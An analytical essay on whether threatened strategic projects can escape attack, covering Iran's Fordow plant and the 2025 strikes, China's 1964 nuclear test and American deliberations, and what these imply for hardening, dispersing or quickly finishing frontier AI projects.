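One way a project can withstand an attack is by absorbing it. If a strike destroys only part of a program, a larger program has more left. Joshi doubted that an attacker would plan on partial destruction, because the attacker would then risk facing an embittered Iran that could still make a bomb.

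The other is speed. A program with more uranium and more centrifuges needs less time to produce a bomb once its leaders decide to, and Iran might finish the critical work, or move its uranium to a secret site, before anyone struck. Joshi stressed that this would pre-empt an attack, which is different from withstanding one. A project has immunity if an attack would fail. It achieves a fait accompli if the attack would come too late, even when the attacker could still flatten every building. Immunity has to last as long as the attacker's interest does, and the attacker can spend that time developing better weapons. A fait accompli needs only a short period in which

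time to finish < time to detect + time to respond

A nuclear test is the standard example of what makes a project immune to attack. In 2012 Iran was far from that point. Inspectors could visit on about two hours' notice, producing enough weapons-grade uranium would have taken months, and building a usable device would have taken another year or so. Iran had also set aside more than half of its 20 percent enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and the rest was not enough for one bomb.

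Joshi concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, used partly to persuade allies to tighten sanctions. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the episode in the Texas National Security Review, supports the point about allies. It describes an Israeli campaign, including real military preparations, to make Washington believe that a strike might be imminent. Barak denied that he was bluffing, and the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service at the time later admitted that he had never been sure. Whatever Barak's motives, Joshi's objection counts most against the nine-month deadline. A steadily shrinking delay is a coherent idea, but it doesn't establish when a government should attack.

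### One mountain, two attackers

The zone also began at different times for different states. In August 2012 Haaretz interviewed an anonymous "decision-maker", who was apparently Barak according to PBS's *Israeli Media Abuzz Over Looming Iran Decision* (2012). He said Iran was not yet close to immunity from the United States, because the Americans had much larger bombers and bombs and could repeat the operation many times. The Jewish Press (2012) quotes him as saying that once Iran was immune to Israel, a matter vital to Israel's survival would be in American hands. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, had told Barak that Israel could give the Iranians "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch" and take out Fordow.

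Barak was not consistent about this. PBS (2012) quotes him making a stronger claim, that Iran would reach a point where probably "not even America" could block it surgically. American planners, however, did not regard Fordow as impregnable, according to a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *Iran Moves Toward Opening Parchin to IAEA* (2012). Joshi put the plant about 80 metres underground and was unsure that even the largest American bunker-buster, which had not yet been used in war, would damage it.

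The two governments also disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. *Restraining an Ally* explains that Israel's threshold was Iran being able to produce a bomb quickly from a hardened and dispersed program, while Obama's was Iran actually producing one. Israel could have relied on the United States to strike later, but it could not be sure that a future president would. Barak recalled telling Obama that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship." The commitment problem can therefore arise between allies as well as between rivals.

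### The strike on Fordow in June 2025

Israel did not attack in 2012. Barak said in CNN's *Interview With Former Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak* (2025) that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had then expected a strike to delay Iran by two and a half to three and a half years, but could not persuade even the inner cabinet to attack. The interview took place on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. By then he thought that Israel alone could delay the program by several weeks or perhaps a month, and the United States by no more than a few months. He also thought Fordow was probably beyond Israel's capacity.

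On these figures, Israel declined an attack expected to delay Iran by about three years and later carried out one expected to delay it by about a month. Either c in the formula had fallen a great deal or delay was no longer Israel's main aim, and both seem likely. Iran and Hezbollah could do less harm in return, and Barak spoke of forcing Iran into a more convincing agreement, destroying its missile production and leaving the Americans to complete the work.

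The Americans joined nine days later, early on 22 June Iran time. B-2 stealth bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, which weigh about 13,600 kilograms each, on Fordow and Natanz, and American forces also struck Isfahan. The National's *War of words rages over Iran nuclear damage reports* (2025) describes this as the bomb's first operational use and reports six entry craters at Fordow.

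Published assessments of the damage to the Fordow hall disagreed immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States believed it had achieved "destruction of capabilities there". European Security & Defence's *Debate rages over Iran damage* (2025) reports that at the same briefing General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, declined to give an opinion because the damage assessment was still pending. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that the entrance had collapsed and the infrastructure was damaged, but that the underground part had survived. Fortune (2025) quotes the White House calling this "flat-out wrong". A Washington think tank on proliferation judged from the craters that the bombs had exploded inside the site, possibly doing immense damage to the centrifuges. The War Zone's *Claims swirl over extent of damage from attacks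 on Iranian nuclear facilities* pointed out at the time that such early reports rarely carry high confidence.

There was less disagreement about the centrifuges themselves. Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any at the three sites had survived, because the machines are so sensitive and the explosives were so powerful. He called those at Fordow "no longer operational", according to Ynet's *IAEA chief*. In The Hill's *UN watchdog* (2025), he rejected the word "annihilated" but spoke of "enormous damage". He and the leaked assessment could both be right, because a hall can remain standing when nothing inside it works.

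The widest disagreement was over how long the strikes had delayed the whole program. President Trump said that the sites had been obliterated. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and other American officials put the setback at around two years. The leaked assessment put it at a few months, and Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reports that Grossi's early statements also pointed to months. The length of the delay depends heavily on what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, and on 13 June its foreign minister had notified Grossi that Iran was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and equipment. An estimate based on the destroyed plants will come out at years, but one that assumes the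 uranium survived and a small hidden plant could finish enriching it will come out at months.

AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the IAEA could not provide any information on the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, and that satellite pictures showed activity at Fordow that the agency could not explain. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. According to The Times of Israel, the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than the uninspected one at Isfahan, but the IAEA was still asking Iran to report their status.

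If Grossi is right about the centrifuges, Fordow failed to protect them from the United States, though the uranium may well have survived because it was hidden and stored in tunnels. Joshi had expected an attacker to hold back unless it could neutralise nearly everything, but Israel and the United States attacked without any assurance of destroying the uranium.

### Shutting out one attacker and drawing in another

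Fordow's depth protected it from Israel, but an attacker who cannot destroy a site alone has a reason to recruit someone who can. In 2011 and 2012, Israel used the prospect of its own strike to press Washington for crippling sanctions and a credible military threat. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that many in the American government would have seen an Israeli raid as an attempt to draw the United States into war with Iran. Barak recalled that a confidant of Netanyahu had suggested striking two weeks before the 2012 presidential election, when Obama would have felt compelled to support it. In June 2025, before the United States attacked Fordow with a weapon that Israel did not have, Sanam Vakil of the British think tank Chatham House told CNN that Israel might be trying to bring in the United States to do what it could not do alone.

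The United States did not always join in when Israel wanted to attack Iran. In 2012 the Obama administration tightened sanctions and restrained Israel, and it eventually negotiated the nuclear agreement of 2015. Israel had a strong motive to attack but limited means. The United States had the means, but in Barak's words stopping Iran was "an important interest" for Washington and "a vital interest" for Israel. Nobody bombed Fordow for almost sixteen years after it became public. Iran was safe as long as no attacker had both Israel's motive and America's bombs, but an alliance could combine them. A project that plans its defences only against its most hostile rival will overlook the danger that a stronger ally will join the attack.

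It is unclear how much Fordow's depth contributed to the American strike. Between 2012 and 2025, Iran's uranium stock grew much larger, its ability to retaliate shrank, and an American president more willing to use force took office. Any of these changes might have been enough to bring about a strike even if Fordow had not been built under a mountain. But the mountain stayed the same throughout, and it did not prevent the strike once the risk of attacking had fallen.

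## Whether an AI project could become immune in time

Iran could hope to revive its nuclear program with a few hundred centrifuges in a small secret plant. A frontier AI project could not be rebuilt from so small a core, and in 2026 its computing is in very large buildings at known addresses. To become immune, a project would have to remove this exposure, or deter its rival from attacking, before the rival acted.

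### What an attacker can already find

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a fair idea of what an outsider can learn. It estimates that the computing equipment at the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego draws on average. The next largest sites were Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Microsoft is building one in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

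Epoch's researchers work from company announcements, building permits, satellite pictures and sometimes drone or heat images. They expect about 80 percent of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A rival's intelligence service has better cameras and can recruit spies. But Epoch has trouble finding sites below about 100 megawatts, and nobody can tell from pictures of a building what its computers are doing. One site can run many jobs at once, and it may not be training a frontier model.

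Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have modelled a country's AI capability as a combination of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people, each of which a rival could try to degrade, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Frontier sites put tens of thousands of processors into a single building, and a country that cannot make its own chips depends on suppliers who may stop selling. These weaknesses compound one another. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the price of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, largely because of the chips. A project that lost a site the size of New Carlisle would therefore need that much money and a willing supplier to replace it.

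### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent drones at American data centres in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud division said that Iran had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it (Fortune, 2026). An Iranian news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of its suspected role in supporting enemy forces. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. He also notes that operators have designed their fences and cameras to stop people on the ground, and that an attack can take a site offline without hitting its computer halls, because much of the supporting equipment stands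 outside.

The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and started fires, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. In April a second cluster of Amazon data centres in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE clusters.

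Amazon divides each region into several clusters so that customers can keep working when one fails. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (an AZ is one of these clusters). Most customers had followed Amazon's advice to move their work to other regions before the second cluster failed, and they kept their data. Amazon designed the redundancy within a region for accidents, and an enemy can overcome it by continuing to attack.

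The Gulf strikes are evidence about d, the delay in the condition vd < c, under which a project is safe. More than six months after the strikes, Amazon had not restored the Bahrain region, and it promised its next report for early 2027. A government racing for AGI would presumably rebuild faster than a company that can send its customers elsewhere, though it would be replacing scarcer equipment. The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could reach a site in Indiana or in the interior of China, because the Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war.

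### Burying, spreading or hiding the work

The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and is now working out what protecting it would involve. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". No strike followed. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports, from anonymous sources, that the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them perhaps underground and with air defences. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* also lists blast-resistant concrete, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling as possible protections. Officials are considering mountain sites only for the most sensitive data, and most of the country is flat. G42,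 the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

Builders expect to continue the $30 billion first phase while the officials deliberate. This is a common difficulty with hardening an AI project, because the work a rival fears goes on in the current buildings before the next generation brings protection.

Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres are hard to bury. They also think that fixing this and the other weaknesses soon would take so much time and effort that a project would fall behind its competitors. Wildeford and Delaney disagree, arguing that advances in distributed computing may let developers train a model across many ordinary sites, that a determined government could build data centres underground or hide them, and that a project could move its training elsewhere after a strike or rebuild what it lost. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and neither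 side supports its position with engineering estimates.

To keep each site below 100 megawatts, the size at which Epoch begins to have trouble finding them, a project would have to split New Carlisle into roughly 11 sites, Microsoft's planned Wisconsin campus into 23 and the UAE's campus into 50. Each site would need its own power, cooling and guards. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in 18 months, so a project that took that long to disperse its current computing would finish with about a sixth as much as the largest single site.

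Developers could have spread their computing out, but they keep building bigger sites. Epoch says they do this because more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. That suggests dispersal slows a project down, though these companies chose their designs without expecting missiles, and a threatened government might accept a slower run. If dispersal stretched a 12-month project to 15 months, it would improve the chance of finishing only if the monthly hazard fell by more than a fifth. That seems achievable against bombing but doubtful against covert sabotage, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, and a run that needs all of them will stop when any one fails.

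A project's location is hard to hide when the permits, power lines and chip purchases are already on record. Hiding what a known site is doing is easier, since the same machines can serve customers one week and run AI researchers the next. A rival would then know where to attack but not when. A nervous rival may also treat every large site as a threat.

### Copies, theft and the power to retaliate

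An AI project has one advantage that Iran lacked. It can copy its weights to storage on other continents, where no strike on the data centre will touch them, much as Amazon's customers saved their data by moving it. This preserves the progress already made, but to go further the project must run the model, and to attempt an intelligence recursion it must run thousands of copies at once, which again takes a large data centre.

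Every extra copy also gives a thief another chance. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, but that advances in AI-assisted cyberattack or cyberdefence could change this. Theft can take away the lead that the project was racing to gain, even though it destroys nothing and so doesn't count as an attack in the usual sense. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM called theft arguably a type of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. A rival that expects to steal the finished model has less reason to bomb the data centre, which lowers v, so a project that secured its weights perfectly might be more likely to be bombed.

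The threat of retaliation best protects the states that most need it. The United States and China can back their projects with nuclear arsenals, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no rival seems eager to test how damaging an attack would have to be. So c is very high for a missile strike on either country and much lower for covert sabotage. Rock and concrete protect against missiles, which the threat of retaliation already discourages, but do little against covert intrusion. A superpower's project would therefore probably gain more immunity by spending on computer security and on vetting staff and suppliers than by spending on tunnels. The UAE cannot threaten retaliation in the same way, so it has more reason to build underground.

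### Protection that the AI itself might supply

If ordinary protection is too slow, the racer has to hope that the system it is building will provide better protection. The system might defend the project's computers, make new weapons and defences possible, or enable the state to disarm its rival.

Automated cyberdefence would probably come first, because software does not have to be manufactured. A capable enough system could look for intruders and repair flaws around the clock, and copies of it could start work at every site on the day training ended. But it would have to start on machines that a rival might already have penetrated, and some repairs would require replacing equipment. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers a stronger system, an AGI that could find every enemy intrusion and also disable the enemy's command networks. He thinks this could give conventional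 forces a great advantage, at least for a while, but does not know whether it is realistic or whether a state could do it without the other side noticing beforehand. If both sides had such tools, he expects them to make peace slightly more likely, since neither side could be sure that a complicated military operation would work.

Even a perfect cyberdefence would not stop a bomb, but new air and missile defences might, and they need not be as effective as debates about superintelligence usually assume. A national shield against nuclear attack has to be nearly perfect, because a few warheads are enough to destroy a country's largest cities. A data centre's defences only have to reduce the expected delay from an attack until the attack is no longer worth making. Existing interceptors may do that against a small salvo, and better ones would do it against a larger one.

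Fearon expects a delay between an AGI's ideas and their military use, which could keep a project from becoming immune in time. Engineering and production account for part of the delay, but he also points to the thousands of small decisions that organisations must make before they can use a new weapon. People disagree about those decisions and hold information they don't share. Fearon regards this as a limit on collective choice that more intelligence doesn't remove. Barnett and Scher likewise treat turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from building the AI.

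### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear rival

An AI project would be most fully protected if its rival could not strike at all, but Fearon does not expect AGI to achieve this against a well-prepared nuclear power. He objects to arguments that assume AGI can do anything physics allows, because their proponents can answer any objection by imagining another power. He argues that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict which route a general will take if the general decides by a private coin toss, or reliably forecast how a long chain of events will turn out when nobody has ever been able to run a test.

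A state that wanted to escape nuclear vulnerability would need either a strike that destroyed all of the enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. It would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at the same moment for the strike to succeed. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and the enemy could add decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be too hard for any computer. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would have only temporary effects, so it would have to accompany bombing or the overthrow of the government.

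In his view, the defence is harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, attackers can add cheap decoys, and a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. He notes that Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. He draws a comparison with North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of its adversaries but whose weapons still make an invasion extremely dangerous. He thinks neither economic growth from AGI nor a superb defence industry would change that.

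The contrary claim is that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* doubts this claim but sets out the usual argument for it. Large numbers of AGI systems could do most or all work, which would enormously speed up economic and technological progress, and a state that far ahead in wealth and technology would also have military superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single invention than on how fast the leader could develop and field new ones, since a rival that countered one weapon might then face three more.

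The underlying disagreement is about whether a rival can adapt in time. Fearon admits that lags matter and that a defender would benefit from time to adjust. If the leader's weapons improved ten times as fast as the rival's countermeasures, his argument would be in doubt. But the rival has the easier task, because it needs only a few weapons to survive and get through and can use existing methods, while the leader has to find nearly all the rival's weapons with no chance to practise. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a forthcoming analysis by Coates, who judges a decisive advantage unlikely for technical reasons. Fearon's case seems stronger on present evidence, although he allows an exception that nobody can assess, an AGI that could control people's minds.

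If he is right, a rival could still attack a project that finishes first. The rival would also have less reason to attack, because its own nuclear weapons would continue to protect it from conquest. But its decision would depend on its beliefs, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the advantage would last.

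### The exposure period

When a project finishes training a powerful model, its data centre is as easy to damage as before, because the roof, power supply and interceptors have not changed. Any estimate of the racer's chances has to include the exposure period, which is the time between building a powerful system and fielding the protection it makes possible.

In the simple model of the race, a project with 12 months to go and an attack hazard of 0.05 a month had a 0.55 chance of finishing. This assumes the system is protected as soon as it is built. If building protection takes another six months, T becomes 18 months and the chance drops to 0.41. A project that has completed its system runs a 26 percent risk of losing it during those six months.

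The hazard probably won't stay the same. A rival that hesitated while the system was only a possibility may act once it exists, especially if it knows protection is coming. The table shows what happens if the hazard doubles to 0.10 as soon as training ends.

| Months spent building protection | Chance of finishing, hazard stays at 0.05 | Chance of finishing, hazard doubles after training |
|---|---|---|
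| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If racing needs a better than one-in-three chance of finishing, as in the model's main example, the project can be exposed for at most about ten months at the steady hazard, or about five if the hazard doubles. The delays Fearon expects could easily be longer than either.

Partial protection would help against a rival who relies on covert sabotage, but not against one who relies on bombing. If automated cyberdefence halved the hazard from the first day of a six-month exposure period, the chance of finishing would be 0.47, the same as for a three-month period at the full hazard.

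A project could also harden itself against sabotage before building the AI system. This would lengthen the early part of the schedule, when the rival is less alarmed, to shorten the later part, when the rival is most alarmed. In the model, the order makes no difference if the hazard is constant. If the hazard doubles after training, six months of hardening gives a 0.41 chance of becoming immune in time when done first, against 0.30 when done last. Early hardening has to use ordinary methods, since the AI that might have designed something better does not exist yet. A rival may also read the hardening as a sign of hostile intent.

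### How long a recursion would take, and how long a rival needs

An intelligence recursion could greatly shorten T, but the days or weeks that Abecassis thinks possible are much shorter than the months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja cite.

Much of this gap depends on how far AI research has to go and how much AIs speed it up by doing the research themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assumed a tenfold speed-up, at which a decade of ordinary progress takes a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, has talked of doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month". Doing it in a month would need a speed-up of 120 times, and doing it in two weeks would need about 260. At a tenfold speed-up, two weeks would cover only about five months of ordinary progress. A recursion could therefore finish in two weeks only if superintelligence is already close or AIs can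 do research hundreds of times faster than people. Experiments take computing time, and a recursion that lasts days has to use the chips already installed, because nobody can manufacture new ones that quickly. This makes the longer estimates more plausible, but it doesn't rule out a short recursion that begins when little work remains.

A fait accompli also depends on how quickly the rival notices and responds. Noticing could be slow, because a recursion would look the same in satellite pictures as a busy month of customer traffic. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could judge an AI system's offensive abilities even if its developers worked in the open. The defender of MAIM who commented on their essay replied that a recursion would probably take months and be discernible. A rival with good spies might discover a year-long recursion in the first few months and still have most of the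 year to act, but to respond to a two-week recursion it would need its spies in place and its orders drafted beforehand.

Intelligence agencies and cyber commands do prepare in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja describe spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it as the ordinary work of such agencies, even when little is at stake. Iran struck Amazon's data centres a day after the war began, so the physical part of a response can be quick. But Iran was already at war, and it never carried out its threat against Stargate UAE. A government at peace would have to decide to attack a nuclear power based on uncertain intelligence, and that decision could easily take longer than the recursion.

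A short recursion doesn't remove the exposure period. Suppose that the rival discovers the recursion as it begins, that it lasts two weeks, and that the project then needs six months to build protection. At a hazard of 0.05 a month, the project would survive to the end about 72 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if the recursion took 12 months. If the discovery instead alarms the rival so much that it has an even chance of striking in any given month, the project would still probably get through the two-week recursion, but its chance of surviving both that and the following six months would be about 1 percent. Speed therefore protects a project well against a hesitant rival, but it helps against a determined one only if the first thing the new system produces is protection that nobody has to build. Cyberdefence is the only candidate that comes close.

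## Finishing before the other side acts: China, Israel and North Korea

China, Israel and North Korea each built nuclear weapons while an enemy was considering an attack on the program or had openly threatened one. Unlike Iran at Fordow, none of them relied on a mountain to protect the work. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of whether a threatened project can escape attack by finishing first. But governments building a bomb usually hurry anyway, so isolating the effect of the fear of attack takes some care.

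### What a finished weapon changes

A fait accompli works only if the rival would rather live with the completed change than accept the consequences of reversing it. A finished nuclear weapon can make a rival choose to live with the change, even when the nuclear sites remain as easy to bomb as before.

An attack is not worth making when vd < c, where d is the delay in months, v is the value of each month to the attacker, and c is the attacker's cost. A finished weapon can lower v and raise c even if d stays the same. Once a country has built a few bombs and moved them, wrecking its factories gives the attacker months in which the rival has fewer bombs than it would otherwise have had, and these are worth less than months in which it has none. The cost also rises, because a surviving bomb might land on one of the attacker's cities.

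In a made-up example, a strike would delay a rival's nuclear program by 48 months. Each month without the rival's bomb is worth 1 unit to the attacker, and the strike would do the attacker 30 units of harm, so it gains 18 by striking. If the rival already has a few finished bombs in hiding, slowing the growth of its arsenal is worth perhaps 0.2 a month, and the same delay is worth about 10. If there is also a 5 percent chance of losing a city that the attacker values at 1,000, the expected harm rises from 30 to 80. Either change alone would be enough to deter a rational attacker.

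The example assumes the state already has bombs that the attacker cannot find and that could reach a target. A test explosion guarantees none of this. It uses up a device, which may have been too heavy for any aircraft or missile the state owns, and it reveals to every rival how far the program has come. The bombs also deter only a rival that knows or suspects they exist.

### American plans against China's program

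According to one of his advisers, President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show how far his administration went to find a way to stop it. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese plants. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

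The Pentagon then considered acting without him. On 31 July it asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to attack with conventional weapons, and they completed one in mid-December. The plan needed so many flights that the chiefs suggested considering nuclear weapons instead. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the reactor site at Baotou without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the failed 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

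Some of this thinking was public. Kennedy told reporters on 1 August 1963 that he would like to take steps to make a nuclear China less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to prevent China from becoming a nuclear power, by whatever means. Washington never issued a formal threat, but Beijing had good reason to think it was under threat.

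### The choice Mao faced in September 1964

China started its program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped until June 1959, when it withdrew its promise of a sample bomb. The Nuclear Museum describes intense paranoia in Beijing afterward, because the Soviets had helped build China's nuclear sites and knew exactly where they were. The Chinese government ordered a new weapons facility at a secret location.

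In August 1964 Chinese workers assembled a complete device to check its design. The Star's *How China used a ‘paper tiger’* (2024) reports that Chinese intelligence was then warning that the Americans, or even the Soviets, might be considering action against the program. A fifteen-member commission under Premier Zhou Enlai met on 16 and 17 September to discuss when to test. Four days later Zhou gave Mao three options in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964). China could test between mid-October and early November, or wait until April or May 1965 and also test an air-dropped bomb at about the same time. It could also postpone the test on strategic grounds, to fit in with the building of a second set of bases and the production of missiles and warheads.

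Fear of attack could support either testing a bomb at once or waiting until China's new bases were ready. A test would reveal China's progress to the United States and the Soviet Union before it had any weapon to deter them, which was a reason to get the bases and missiles first. But a rival might attack before those were ready, and a demonstrated bomb might make it hesitate. An AI project choosing between hardening early and finishing early faces much the same problem.

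Mao chose to test early. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from M. Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese military strategy, quotes his reason: "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." He thought of the bomb as a means of intimidation that China might never use, which would make it useful as soon as other countries saw it, even if China could not yet deliver it. The Star dates his order to 20 September, but Zhou was still asking for a decision on the evening of the 21st, so Mao probably decided a little later.

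China's leaders took the risk of a raid seriously up to the test. On 11 October, in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al*, Zhou (1964) asked the general staff to take charge of air defence and the minister responsible for the program to oversee the removal of documents, equipment and instruments. A raid would then have destroyed buildings but spared much of what the program had learned. On 16 October China exploded a device of about 22 kilotons at Lop Nur, in the western desert.

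### How much the fear hurried China

Mao's choice brought the test forward by six or seven months compared with waiting for the spring, and perhaps by years compared with waiting for the new bases, though Zhou gave no date for them. It did not speed up the building of the bomb, because the device was ready and the plant at Lanzhou had been producing suitable uranium since January.

China had been hurrying its program since well before that September. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, writes that the government set up Zhou's commission in November 1962 to speed up the first explosion, eight months before the Pentagon asked for its attack plan. The hurry continued after the test. In January 1965 Mao complained that another three years for a hydrogen bomb was too slow. Liu Jie, the minister in charge, justified a target of 1968 by saying that China would then have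 gone from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other nuclear state. His reason was prestige, rather than a concern that a single test had not made China safe. Chinese scientists reached the goal in December 1966.

Even the choice of day had little to do with the threat. According to ThePrint, the leadership moved the test from early to mid-October to avoid the foreign dignitaries visiting for China's national day, then waited for good weather. Fear of attack probably led China to choose autumn over spring, but there is little sign that it affected the timing further.

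### Why the United States let the test happen

On 15 September 1964, the day before Zhou's commission met, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed it would be better to let China test than to attack it without provocation, and Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. Mao was therefore trying to get ahead of an American attack that Washington had just decided against. Beijing could not know this, and it also had to consider the Soviet Union. Also on 15 September, Khrushchev, in a dispute over the border, threatened to defend it with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation".

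The American decision not to attack had little to do with how fast China was building its bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in April that an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had earlier judged that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its own territory. If that was right, each month of delay would have benefited the United States little.

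Others in Washington valued delay more highly. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, thought a delay of two to five years could be quite important, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still drawn to using force. But the Soviets refused to take part, and Johnson, who was running for election as the peace candidate, did not want a war with China.

American intelligence was also too poor to plan a reliable strike. Burr and Richelson describe an estimate of 26 August in which analysts recognised the test site from satellite photographs but predicted no explosion before the end of the year. They assumed that China would use plutonium and that its reactor at Baotou had not made enough. China used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant the analysts thought was behind schedule. Robert Johnson believed that a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but this would not have affected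 the supply of uranium for the bomb. On 15 October, the day before the explosion, CIA scientists conceded that a test could come at any time but wrote that they expected it within six to eight months.

Waiting might still have been more dangerous for China. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam, which it did in 1965. Johnson avoided any action likely to bring China into the war. He might have done so even if China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, but its nuclear program would then have been a more tempting target.

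The explosion did not change American policy on attacking China much. Before the test, Johnson's advisers would consider an attack only if other hostilities broke out, and afterwards only if China first attacked its neighbours. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, demanded strikes before China could deliver its bombs, but Washington refused. A committee that Johnson appointed to study the spread of nuclear weapons considered attacking the Chinese plants but rejected the idea. In 1965 American navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, though China was far from having one ready.

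Washington also tried to reduce the political effect of the test. On 29 September, partly to spoil the surprise, the State Department told reporters that China might soon explode a device. After the explosion, Johnson played down its importance and repeated American promises to defend Asian allies. The world's reaction was fairly restrained, except in Taiwan. A state that counts on frightening its rivals with a sudden success therefore risks having a rival see it coming and announce it first.

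### The Soviet threat of 1969

China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and had tested hydrogen bombs by 1969. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August, as border fighting continued, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviets meant to attack. In October senior Chinese figures left Beijing as a precaution, and on the 18th Lin Biao, the defence minister, ordered the armed forces to prepare for an attack that might be nuclear.

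China had finished its bomb five years earlier, but the bomb gave it only limited protection against the Soviet Union. The Soviets knew many of the Chinese sites, had forces close by, and had a stronger motive than the Americans had in 1964 because of the border conflict. China had few nuclear weapons, and none of its missiles could reach Moscow. A Soviet planner could imagine destroying the arsenal on the ground before China used it, so c had risen less than Mao might have hoped.

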